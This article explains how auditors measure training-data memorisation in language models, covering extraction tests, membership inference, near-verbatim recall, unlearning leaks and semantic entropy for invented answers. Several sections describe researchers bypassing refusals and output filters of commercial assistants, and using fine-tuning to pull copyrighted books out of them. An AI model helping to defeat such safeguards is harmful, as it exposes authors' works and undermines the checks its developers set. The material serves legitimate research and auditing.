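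Many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and may come from differences between editions of the novel. The five-edit allowance would be a poor choice for personal data, where one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless. An auditor should set the allowance according to the text and also report the exact-match figure.

### One book at a time

The memorisation rates that developers publish are usually averages over passages drawn at random from the training data. An author can learn almost nothing from them about one novel. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. If a model had memorised one of those books completely and none of the others, a random sample of 10,000 passages would probably include nothing from that book, and the measured rate would be zero.

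Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested whole books instead. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of a book, which made about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they computed the probability that the model would generate the last fifty tokens (the suffix) when given the first fifty, and counted the suffix as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. *Coverage* is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix. The overlap matters because the researchers did not know how the developer had split the text for training, and text that can't be extracted from one starting point may be extracted from another a few words later.

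They applied this to 14 models and 200 books, 100 of them drawn at random from Books3. The other 100 included books by authors suing Meta, some very popular titles and some obscure ones. The experiments took 394 days of processor time.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had an average extraction rate of about 0.6 per cent on random passages from Books3, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table gives coverage for two other books as the required probability rises.

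| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
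| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Size explains only part of the difference between the models. Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* had 49.1 per cent coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, against 3.9 per cent in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. The most heavily memorised books were often popular, but popularity does not reliably predict memorisation. The researchers chose half of the sample by hand, so it cannot show how many of the 200,000 books a model has memorised.

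A short prompt can also cause a low figure. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. Some stretches of the books were not extracted at any length tested, but an auditor who finds little with 50 tokens should still try longer prefixes before telling an author that the model has not memorised the book.

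Cooper and colleagues ran two checks for false positives. The first used Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books. When tested on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it completed only widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. The second tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came close to the threshold. A match on a famous quotation is therefore memorisation, but not evidence that the model trained on that particular book.

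An auditor measuring coverage supplies true text for every prefix, so high coverage does not mean that someone without the book could get it out of the model. The *Harry Potter* recovery from Llama 3.1 70B avoided this problem by starting with just "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first characters of the novel. The researchers had the model generate 50 tokens at a time with standard beam search, adding each piece to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, they dropped the oldest tokens, so from then on it contained only what the model had written. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, where the program inserted the next chapter number. With no other help, the model continued to the end of the book. The method involves no random choices, so anyone who repeats it with the same set-up should get the same text. This is an extreme case, and the method would not recover most of the other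 books the researchers tested.

### Memorised but out of reach

The 0.1 per cent threshold was a deliberately cautious choice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replace it with one measured on text that the model cannot have memorised. The auditor collects $N$ control passages of the same kind as the passage under test, such as Wikipedia entries written after the training data end, and computes the probability of every suffix in the same way. The result for the tested passage is

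$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If the tested passage were another unseen text, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A value of 0.001 or lower would then come up at most once in a thousand such tests. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the lowest possible value is about 0.0002.

At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, this test classified 2.64 per cent of the Wikipedia passages as memorised with fifty-token suffixes, but only 1.06 per cent with ten-token suffixes, even though the raw success rate was much higher for ten tokens. A short suffix is so easy to guess that the test can count it as memorised only when the model gives it a probability close to 1.

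A single book is not a random sample, so the researchers compared it with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works from the later book, then set the threshold at the highest probability that any remaining suffix reached. Removing quotations matters because *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which a model will have been trained on many times. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, far below 0.1 per cent.

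By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But sampling with 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3 per cent of the book exactly, or 18.7 per cent allowing five edits. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to keep the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the comparison and that someone could also generate in a realistic number of attempts.

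The weak point of the comparison is the match between the two books, because a later novel, even by the same author, may happen to be less predictable than the earlier one. But when the researchers raise the threshold a hundred-thousandfold, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeds it, so most of the finding would hold even if the books were fairly badly matched. An auditor with the weights has a real advantage over anyone who can only sample, because the one-pass calculation detects traces of training that would never appear in an output.

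### Text the model has partly memorised

A model can get nearly every token of a passage right without recalling it in full. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) proposes counting the errors. Chen and Shokri give the model the true text up to each position in the suffix and count an error when the true next token is not the model's first choice. For Pythia 6.9B and ten-token suffixes, 10.5 per cent of the training passages had no errors and about 19 per cent had one or two. They describe every passage with at least one error, 89.5 per cent of the total, as partly memorised.

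That label is too strong. Language is predictable, so any competent model will rank some of the next ten tokens first in text it has never seen. Chen and Shokri measured only training passages, so their figures cannot separate memory from good guessing. Ten tokens is also the length at which the false positives on Wikipedia were common.

Their extraction method gives better evidence. At each step it compares the large model's probabilities with those of a much smaller model from the same family, which has memorised less, and favours tokens whose probability is unusually high in the large model relative to the small one. This disfavours common words, because both models give them high probabilities. For Pythia 6.9B the method recovered 9.1 per cent of the suffixes with one error and 0.2 per cent of those with two, none of which greedy decoding could have produced. It also got wrong about 13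 per cent of the suffixes that greedy decoding gets right. An auditor could run it on the passages that failed the ordinary test, but should expect it to recover few of them.

### Was the text in the training data at all?

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a certain text. *Membership inference* tries to determine this from the model's behaviour. Training on a text usually raises the probability the model gives it, but nobody can directly observe what the probability would have been without that training, and any model gives a cliché a high probability.

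The strongest methods for testing whether a text was in a model's training data use *reference models*. The auditor trains many models similar to the target, some with the text and some without, and records the probability each assigns to it. If the target's probability for the text is closer to those of the models trained on it, the text was probably in the target's training data. Training that many models similar to a large commercial one is too expensive to be practical.

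Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to find out how well the approach can work. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text ranks above a randomly chosen one not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. With 128 reference models for each target, and targets trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the best score was 0.699. The largest target's score was 0.553. Training a small target twice on half as much text raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

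Methods that don't use reference models need less compute, but they often do no better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for them, but the unseen texts in those tests were newer than the training texts, so a method could score well by picking up differences in date or topic. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak signal to scale, since large models are trained on huge amounts of text only a few times, so each text affects them less. Recent methods therefore pool evidence from many texts, which makes them usable by a newspaper with thousands of articles but not by the author of a single short story.

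Extraction controls also rely on dates, so they may have the same flaw, but it does less harm because the differences are much larger. A slight change in topic could explain an AUC of 0.6, but it could hardly explain a model reproducing fifty-token passages of a novel with a probability of one half.

Extraction is also the better evidence because it produces the text itself, which anyone can compare with the original. Membership inference produces a score, and even at an AUC of 0.7, an unseen text will score higher than a training text in three comparisons out of ten. Correctly identifying a training text still does not show that the model can reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily membership inference identified a text and how easily they could extract it. However, a model that has memorised a text must have trained on it or on a close copy.

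### Images, and text written out of order

To test an image generator for memorisation, an auditor usually prompts it with the caption of a picture in the training data. The auditor generates many images from the same caption, often hundreds, each starting from different random noise, and compares them with one another. The images ordinarily vary in composition and detail. If many of them are almost identical, the model has probably memorised a particular picture, which the auditor then looks for in the training set.

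The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because near-copies rarely match pixel for pixel. A program can measure the distance between images and pick out the closest pairs, but a person should check the results, because plain backgrounds can make unrelated pictures seem close. A caption that names a national flag will also produce similar images, even if the model hasn't copied any one photograph. It is sensible to start with captions that appear with many copies of the same picture, since repetition makes memorisation more likely.

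Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which turn noise into a picture over a series of steps. Some language models now work in a related way, starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps, in no fixed order. The standard test's split into prefix and suffix is therefore only one way to choose which tokens to hide. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the test by hiding any chosen set of tokens and computing the probability that the model restores all of them. Because the order of filling varies from run to run, the auditor has to average over several runs instead of relying on a single pass.

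The number of steps also affects how much memorised text the model reproduces. When it fills in many blanks at once, it chooses each token without seeing the others. With more steps, it can use the tokens it has already restored. In one example, LLaDA-8B restored an email address correctly in small steps but got it wrong when it filled every blank at once. An auditor who tests such a model only at its fastest setting will therefore tend to underestimate what it has memorised. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked considerably less personal information than models that write from left to right when both were given the same prefixes.

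## Extracting memorised text through an API

The fifty-token test requires a model that continues whatever text it receives, which commercial assistants rarely do. An assistant given half a paragraph from a novel may reply with a question about what the user wants done with it, a comment on the prose, or a refusal to reproduce a copyrighted book.

Even when the model produces the passage, a filter may stop it from reaching the user. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini's API sometimes returns an empty answer with the stop reason "RECITATION", the title of a book and the positions of the match, as it did for *Twilight*, *The Da Vinci Code* and many others. Commercial APIs also rarely provide the log-probabilities an auditor would need to compute a suffix's probability in one pass, so the auditor has to generate text and compare it with the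 original. The auditor can't choose the decoding procedure either, which rules out the beam search that recovered *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. The probability of an exact copy shrinks with every token, so asking for a long text in short pieces works better than asking for it all at once.

Researchers first extracted training data from models without these protections. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-2, which only continues text, could output passages from its training data word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others tested ChatGPT. The standard prompts were largely ineffective, but once the researchers had got around its assistant training, ChatGPT produced memorised text in response to unrelated prompts. The longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters. OpenAI had not published its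 training data, so the researchers compared the output with a large collection of text that it had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least fifty tokens. The matches were good evidence that ChatGPT had memorised some of its training data, but the method was less useful to a publisher with one book to check, because the researchers could not choose which texts came out.

### Thirteen books and four assistants

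Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025, notified the companies on 9 September and waited 90 days before publishing. Eleven of the books are under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. Most of the thirteen were books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, so the sample favoured extraction.

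Each test began with a probe in which the researchers supplied the first part of a book's opening sentence or two and asked for an exact continuation. The probe succeeded if the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60 per cent of the rest of that opening. Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers had to bypass refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1 before going further.

After a successful probe, the researchers asked the system to continue, and kept asking until it refused, announced the end of the book, returned an error or reached a set number of requests. They supplied no more of the book's text, so any later passage that matched the book came from the system. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

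| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the book recovered | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| Refusals bypassed first | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Requests to continue | 480 | 171 | 52 | 31 |
| Longest near-exact passage, in words | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the 4 per cent it reproduced still amounts to about 3,200 words.

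Ahmed and colleagues also recorded what the continuation requests cost for four of the books:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | $119.97 | $2.44 | $8.16 | $1.37 |
| *Frankenstein* | $55.41 | $0.38 | $77.12 | $0.19 |
| *The Hobbit* | $134.87 | $0.52 | $23.40 | $0.16 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | $124.49 | $0.36 | $42.36 | $0.16 |

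The Claude runs were expensive because the generated text stayed in the conversation, and Anthropic charged heavily for long conversations. The GPT-4.1 runs were cheap mainly because the model soon refused to continue. Extracting a book from Claude costs too much to be a substitute for buying the paperback, but a publisher could easily afford to test its best-known titles.

Most of the other runs recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. The main exceptions came from Claude, which produced at least 94 per cent of four books (*Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*) and at least 32 per cent of three more. The opening probe failed on all four systems for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. Percentages can mislead because the books differ so much in length. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* in Grok's output came to about 3,700 words.

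The first table shows that extraction was possible, but Ahmed and colleagues rightly decline to use it to rank the companies. They bypassed refusals on two systems but not on the others, tuned the settings separately for each system, and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. When they tried nine combinations of two Gemini settings that discourage repetition, the share of *Harry Potter* recovered varied widely, and the best combination for that book was not always the best for others. The results therefore do not show how much text a typical attempt would yield, or whether Claude had memorised more than GPT-4.1.

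### Scoring a long and imperfect copy

A generated copy of a whole novel will differ from the original somewhere, so a test for exact equality is useless. Counting every shared phrase would be no better, since any two English novels have thousands of short phrases in common. Ahmed and colleagues devised a score called *near-verbatim recall*, which counts only long passages that follow the book closely. A program calculates it as follows:

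1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order in both. Each part of the book can count only once.
2. Join neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words in each text and the two gaps differ by no more than one word. Then discard every run with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, provided that the two gaps differ by no more than three. Then discard everything with fewer than 100 matching words.
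4. Add up the matching words in the passages that are left and divide by the length of the book. The words in the gaps do not count.

If $m_1,\dots,m_K$ are the numbers of matching words in the remaining passages and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book, then

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_K}{|B|}$$

An output might match a 1,000-word text in runs of 40, 45 and 30 words, with four words between one run and the next in both texts. A four-word gap is too wide for the first round of joining, but each run is kept because it is longer than 20 words. The second round joins all three into one passage with 40 + 45 + 30 = 115 matching words. This is over 100, so the score is 115/1,000, or 11.5 per cent. If the output also contained a 60-word match far from the others, it would be kept in the first round but not joined to anything in the second. It would add nothing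 to the score because it is under 100 words.

The method can discard much real copying. If the 45-word run in the middle were three runs of 15 words, with three words between them, the first round would neither join nor keep them. The outer runs would then be too far apart to join and too short to count alone, and the score would fall from 11.5 per cent to zero. The method can also leave out passages that appear in the wrong order. Ahmed and colleagues accepted these losses to avoid counting coincidences as extraction.

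Close imitation also adds nothing to the recall score. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it described a pale shape slipping between the trunks and a tall, gaunt figure coming out of the trees. George R. R. Martin's scene has the same pale shape and much the same figure, in different words. Ahmed and colleagues saw text of this kind from all four systems, with characters and plot taken from the books, but did not measure how much there was. It might matter to a copyright lawyer, since the law protects against more than word-for-word copying. A high recall score is good evidence of copying, but a score of zero does not mean that the output is original.

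### What a match proves when the training data are secret

The four companies do not publish their training data, so anyone who claims an extraction has to infer, mainly from the length of the match, that the model trained on the passage. A match of fifty tokens, the length used in the standard test and about 37 words of English, is usually enough to rule out coincidence. Ahmed and colleagues required at least 100 matching words.

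Even a long match may have come from the prompt or a web search. Auditors should therefore include as little of the text as possible in the prompt and exclude that part when counting matches. They should also turn off the search tool in every request and keep the log showing that it was off.

Even a match that came from the weights may not show which copy the model learned from. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totalling more than eight trillion tokens, for the longest passages they had extracted from 81 books. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words were missing, which they regard as strong circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on complete books. But when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13 per cent were still missing. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web in some form, so an author who wants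 to prove that a developer used a pirated copy would need better evidence.

As with open-weight models, the best check is to run the same procedure on a text published after the model's training cutoff. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, published digitally on 31 July 2025, and the opening probe failed. That result is reassuring, but it covers only one book, and because the procedure stopped before the second phase, it did not test what repeated requests to continue might produce. A publisher could run a stronger check using twenty or thirty recent titles from its own list.

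To choose such controls, an auditor has to know when the training data end, and a developer's stated cutoff date may be only approximate. *Priced Guidance* (2026), a study of whether language models can come up with future research ideas, offers one way to check the date. Claude Opus 5 received the titles, without subtitles, of 849 research papers listed between May 2023 and August 2026, and had to describe each paper's problem, method and findings. Another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 against a summary of the paper. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for papers from December. An auditor testing Opus 5 would therefore be wise to choose control texts from well into 2026.

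These scores concern what the papers found, not their wording, so they don't show how much text anyone could extract from Opus 5. If the drop does mark the end of the model's data, the December average is still quite high for papers it had mostly not seen. Some of that score probably came from intelligent guesses based on the titles, since a guess is much more likely to match a paper's meaning than a hundred of its words in a row.

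### The argument over five-word matches

Liu and colleagues made a much larger claim than Ahmed and colleagues, and the dispute over it shows how much such results depend on the scoring method. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand summaries of book excerpts into full prose, using fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further on their own examples. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books. According to their abstract, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some of these books.

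This percentage comes from counting every match of five words or more. The researchers generated 100 answers for each excerpt, compared them all with the whole book, and marked a word of the book as covered if it fell within a match in any answer. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls this an invalid measurement. The generated text is about a hundred times as long as the book, so phrases like "two cups on the table" will turn up by chance. Cooper co-authored the Ahmed study and is not neutral, but the argument does not depend on Cooper's neutrality.

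The summaries can also let a model reproduce a novel's wording without having seen the novel. Suppose the novel contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model can easily write the same eight words from those details. Liu and colleagues removed any five-word sequence that also appeared in the prompt, but this would not remove the match, because the summary never has five of the words in a row.

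As a control, they also scored the books against output generated for unrelated books, and the results were well below the main ones. This is a fair test for common phrases, but it cannot detect words leaked by the summary, because the summary belonged to a different book. Cooper points out that detecting those would have required running the full procedure on books published after the models' training. In another control, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on artificial stories instead of real novels. It still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest exact passage was only 18 words, so the measure is counting something besides extraction.

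Cooper complained that the paper did not report the lengths of the matches. A version that reports them supports much of the criticism. In the tests where the model had been fine-tuned on a different author's books, 76.6 per cent of the covered words lay in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent in matches of fifty or more. But passages of at least fifty words, too long to have come from a summary, covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games*. Cooper accepts that some of the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier. Javier Rando, Cooper and others had already used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to recover parts of *New York Times* articles.

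An author reading "85 per cent" is likely to imagine most of a novel in order, but this measure can reach that figure with short fragments that nobody could assemble without owning the book. The obvious remedy is to report the share of the book covered by long matches alone. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o runs alone cost at least $11,500.

### Why a miss proves little

If an auditor tries these methods on a novel and recovers none of the text, that shows only that one procedure failed on one system. The model may never have been trained on the book, or may have been trained on it and memorised little of it. But the model may also have refused, a filter may have removed the answer, or the prompt may have been wrong for that passage.

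In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 refused to continue any book past the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text in further tests, in which they started afresh with the opening sentence of each chapter and tried again after refusals. The later chapters were already in the weights, and an auditor who stopped at the first refusal would have missed them. GPT-4.1 also sometimes answered a request after refusing an identically worded one.

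Meta released both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so researchers can compare them to see what assistant training does to memorised text. Liu and colleagues found that the base model could reproduce up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book. The chat version reproduced very little until they fine-tuned it on novels by Haruki Murakami, after which it reproduced much of the text by other authors. Some of their coverage figures for these models may be too high for the reasons Cooper gives, but the run of 2,680 words is beyond dispute. Assistant training had mostly stopped the model from reproducing the text but had not removed it from the weights.

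A model can have memorised text in its weights even if ordinary users rarely receive it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares what models have memorised with what they output in ordinary use, using open models with public training data. Prompts containing the beginning of a training text could produce the rest even when other prompts rarely did. According to the study, a low rate in ordinary use is not evidence that any given document is safe.

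If 300 independent attempts to extract a passage all fail, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of success on any one attempt is below about 1 per cent. This limit applies only to the prompt and settings tested. At temperature zero the attempts are hardly independent, and all 300 may produce the same output. If most of the answers are refusals, the calculation measures how reliably the system refuses. The auditor should therefore report refusals, empty answers and wrong continuations separately, since only a wrong continuation gives even weak evidence that the model lacks the text.

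### Facts that models were supposed to forget

*Unlearning* is further training intended to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Tests of unlearning are unusual for an auditor because the researchers know what the model once learned. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. The standard measure of success compares the model with one that never trained on those two authors, and a score near 1 means the two models are hard to tell apart. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 and the fourth scored 0.765.

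Gupta and colleagues then used a second model to reword the forty questions about the forgotten authors in eight styles and to revise the prompts that failed. They used another model to judge how much of the right answer each reply revealed. By this measure, between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of the replies leaked something, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 per cent without unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a summary published on 30 November, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

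The leak rates are probably too high. A person checked ten of the replies and found that the judge had got three wrong, two of them by counting a false answer as a leak. One model, asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, invented an architect and a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer. The paper's main example is also weak evidence of a leak, because the "recovered" fact is that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. Gupta and colleagues did not put the reworded questions to a model that had not been trained on the two authors, so it is unknown how many of the leaks were lucky guesses.

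Some of the replies cannot have been guesses, though. One supposedly unlearned model repeated verbatim a 27-word sentence from its training data about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Those authors do not exist outside the benchmark, so the sentence can only have come from training. In at least some cases, the facts had survived unlearning and the standard test had not detected them.

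Leak rates varied widely with the form of the question. Fairly direct questions had leak rates between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent, while multiple-choice versions had rates as low as 45 per cent. When the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages, under 3 per cent of the replies counted as leaks. They scored these replies by shared words, so the figures are not strictly comparable. An auditor who had tried only the translations would have concluded that unlearning had worked almost perfectly.

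*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) includes the comparison that Gupta and colleagues left out. It compares the probability that unlearned models give to the forgotten facts with the probability given by a model that never learned them. Unlearned models that passed when tested with the wordings used in training still gave the facts a clearly higher probability than that model did under new wordings. Several common methods had suppressed only the phrasings they were trained on.

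A multiple-choice test can hide knowledge in a similar way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, describes an Anthropic study of 23 models that had been made to unlearn hacking knowledge. Some scored close to 25 per cent when they had to pick a letter from A to D, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. An auditor using an API that doesn't return log-probabilities would have seen only the poor scores.

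## Finding invented answers by asking repeatedly

Unlike memorised text, an invented answer has no original for an auditor to compare it with. Seeing a false answer once also does not show whether the model was guessing or would give the same answer every time. The auditor therefore asks each question repeatedly and checks whether the answers agree with one another and whether they are true. An ordinary API account is enough for both checks.

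### Setting up the test

1. Write questions with one short, checkable answer. Record each answer and where it came from before testing starts.
2. Add some questions that have no answer.
3. Switch off any search tool and ask each question about ten times, at a temperature above zero and in a new conversation each time.
4. Group the answers by meaning.
5. Score how far the answers agree, and separately score whether they are true.

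Ten answers to the same question at temperature zero will be nearly identical whether or not they are invented, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct. Each repeat needs a new conversation, because otherwise the earlier answers become part of the prompt and can influence the later ones.

Badly chosen questions can make an accurate model look unreliable. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at the bank BNY, includes a question about the size of a criminal jury. Several numbers between 6 and 15 count as correct because jury sizes differ between countries and courts, so a model that varies its answer may not be inventing anything. Kim and colleagues left out questions whose answer was a range of dates or a choice between two things.

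Questions with no answer test whether a model will invent one. Pawar and colleagues wrote 30 sets of five questions about regulatory and financial documents, and gave the models both the documents and the questions. The last question in each set had no answer in the document. For example, one asked for a bank's capital ratio at the end of 2003 when the filing covered 2023. The researchers told the models to reply "Not provided in context" in such cases, but the grader still found invented material in every set it labelled for Llama 3.3 70B. When a question comes without a document, the auditor needs to check that the person or report it mentions really does not exist.

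### Semantic entropy

Counting different wordings as different answers would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The usual remedy is to group two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model can compare each new answer with one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

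*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If $N$ answers fall into groups of size $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_K$, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers that split 5, 3 and 2 give

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum entropy, 2.30 nats, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.33. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

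Disagreement among repeated answers is better evidence than agreement. If a question has only one right answer and ten responses split 5, 3 and 2 between three different answers, at least half of the responses must be false, and the auditor can conclude this without knowing the right answer. A score of zero, meaning that all the responses agree, does not show whether they are true.

### The original experiments

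The method comes from a group at Oxford. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers used five sets of 400 questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic problems. Some of these sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

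For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and calculated the semantic entropy. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and graded it against the reference answer. If the method works, the entropy of the ten should predict whether the single answer is wrong. They scored it by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

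| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its own answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings, without grouping | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's final internal state | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the difference between the first figure and the third. Asked about the function of a protein called stard10, Llama 2 70B gave several confident but unrelated answers, and entropy was high with or without grouping. Its answers to another question all named the industrial sector in different words, and only the ungrouped measure wrongly flagged them as invented.

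The main version of the method weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, which requires log-probabilities. The simpler version, in the formula above, only counts the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found it did about as well.

They used the counting version to check biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. Regenerating a paragraph would not test its claims, because the new version might discuss the person's family where the old one discussed their career. So a program split the biographies into 150 claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that it would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the program measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

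### False answers that stay the same

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time it is asked. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not detect these errors. They use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

Rewording the question catches some invented answers that repeating it misses. Kim and colleagues put trivia and other short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, each in 30 rewordings, with several sets of instructions and five decoding settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62 per cent correctly under at least one condition. They gave confident wrong answers to another 36 per cent under every condition, which Kim and colleagues call confabulation. They never answered the remaining 2 per cent correctly, but expressed doubt at least once.

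The two groups of researchers therefore apply the same word to patterns that only partly overlap:

| Answers to one question | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues' term | Kim and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some right, some wrong | Above zero | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| All wrong, and different each time | High | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| All wrong, and the same each time | Zero | Outside their definition | Confabulation |

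A reported "confabulation rate" means little unless the auditor states which definition it follows. The answers in the bottom row are the most dangerous for a reader, because asking again appears to confirm them. Rewording the question helps only if one of the new versions brings out the right answer. Otherwise, the auditor can find the error only by comparing the answer with an outside record.

Right answers were less common than the 62 per cent suggests. For a typical question in that group, only 17 per cent of the rewordings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13 per cent with Llama. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not give away the answer, but some of these successes could still be luck. A model that picks at random among eight plausible answers each time has a 74 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten rewordings. An auditor can reduce this problem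 by choosing questions with many possible answers, such as exact dates and full names, and by requiring two or three right answers before concluding that the model has learned the fact.

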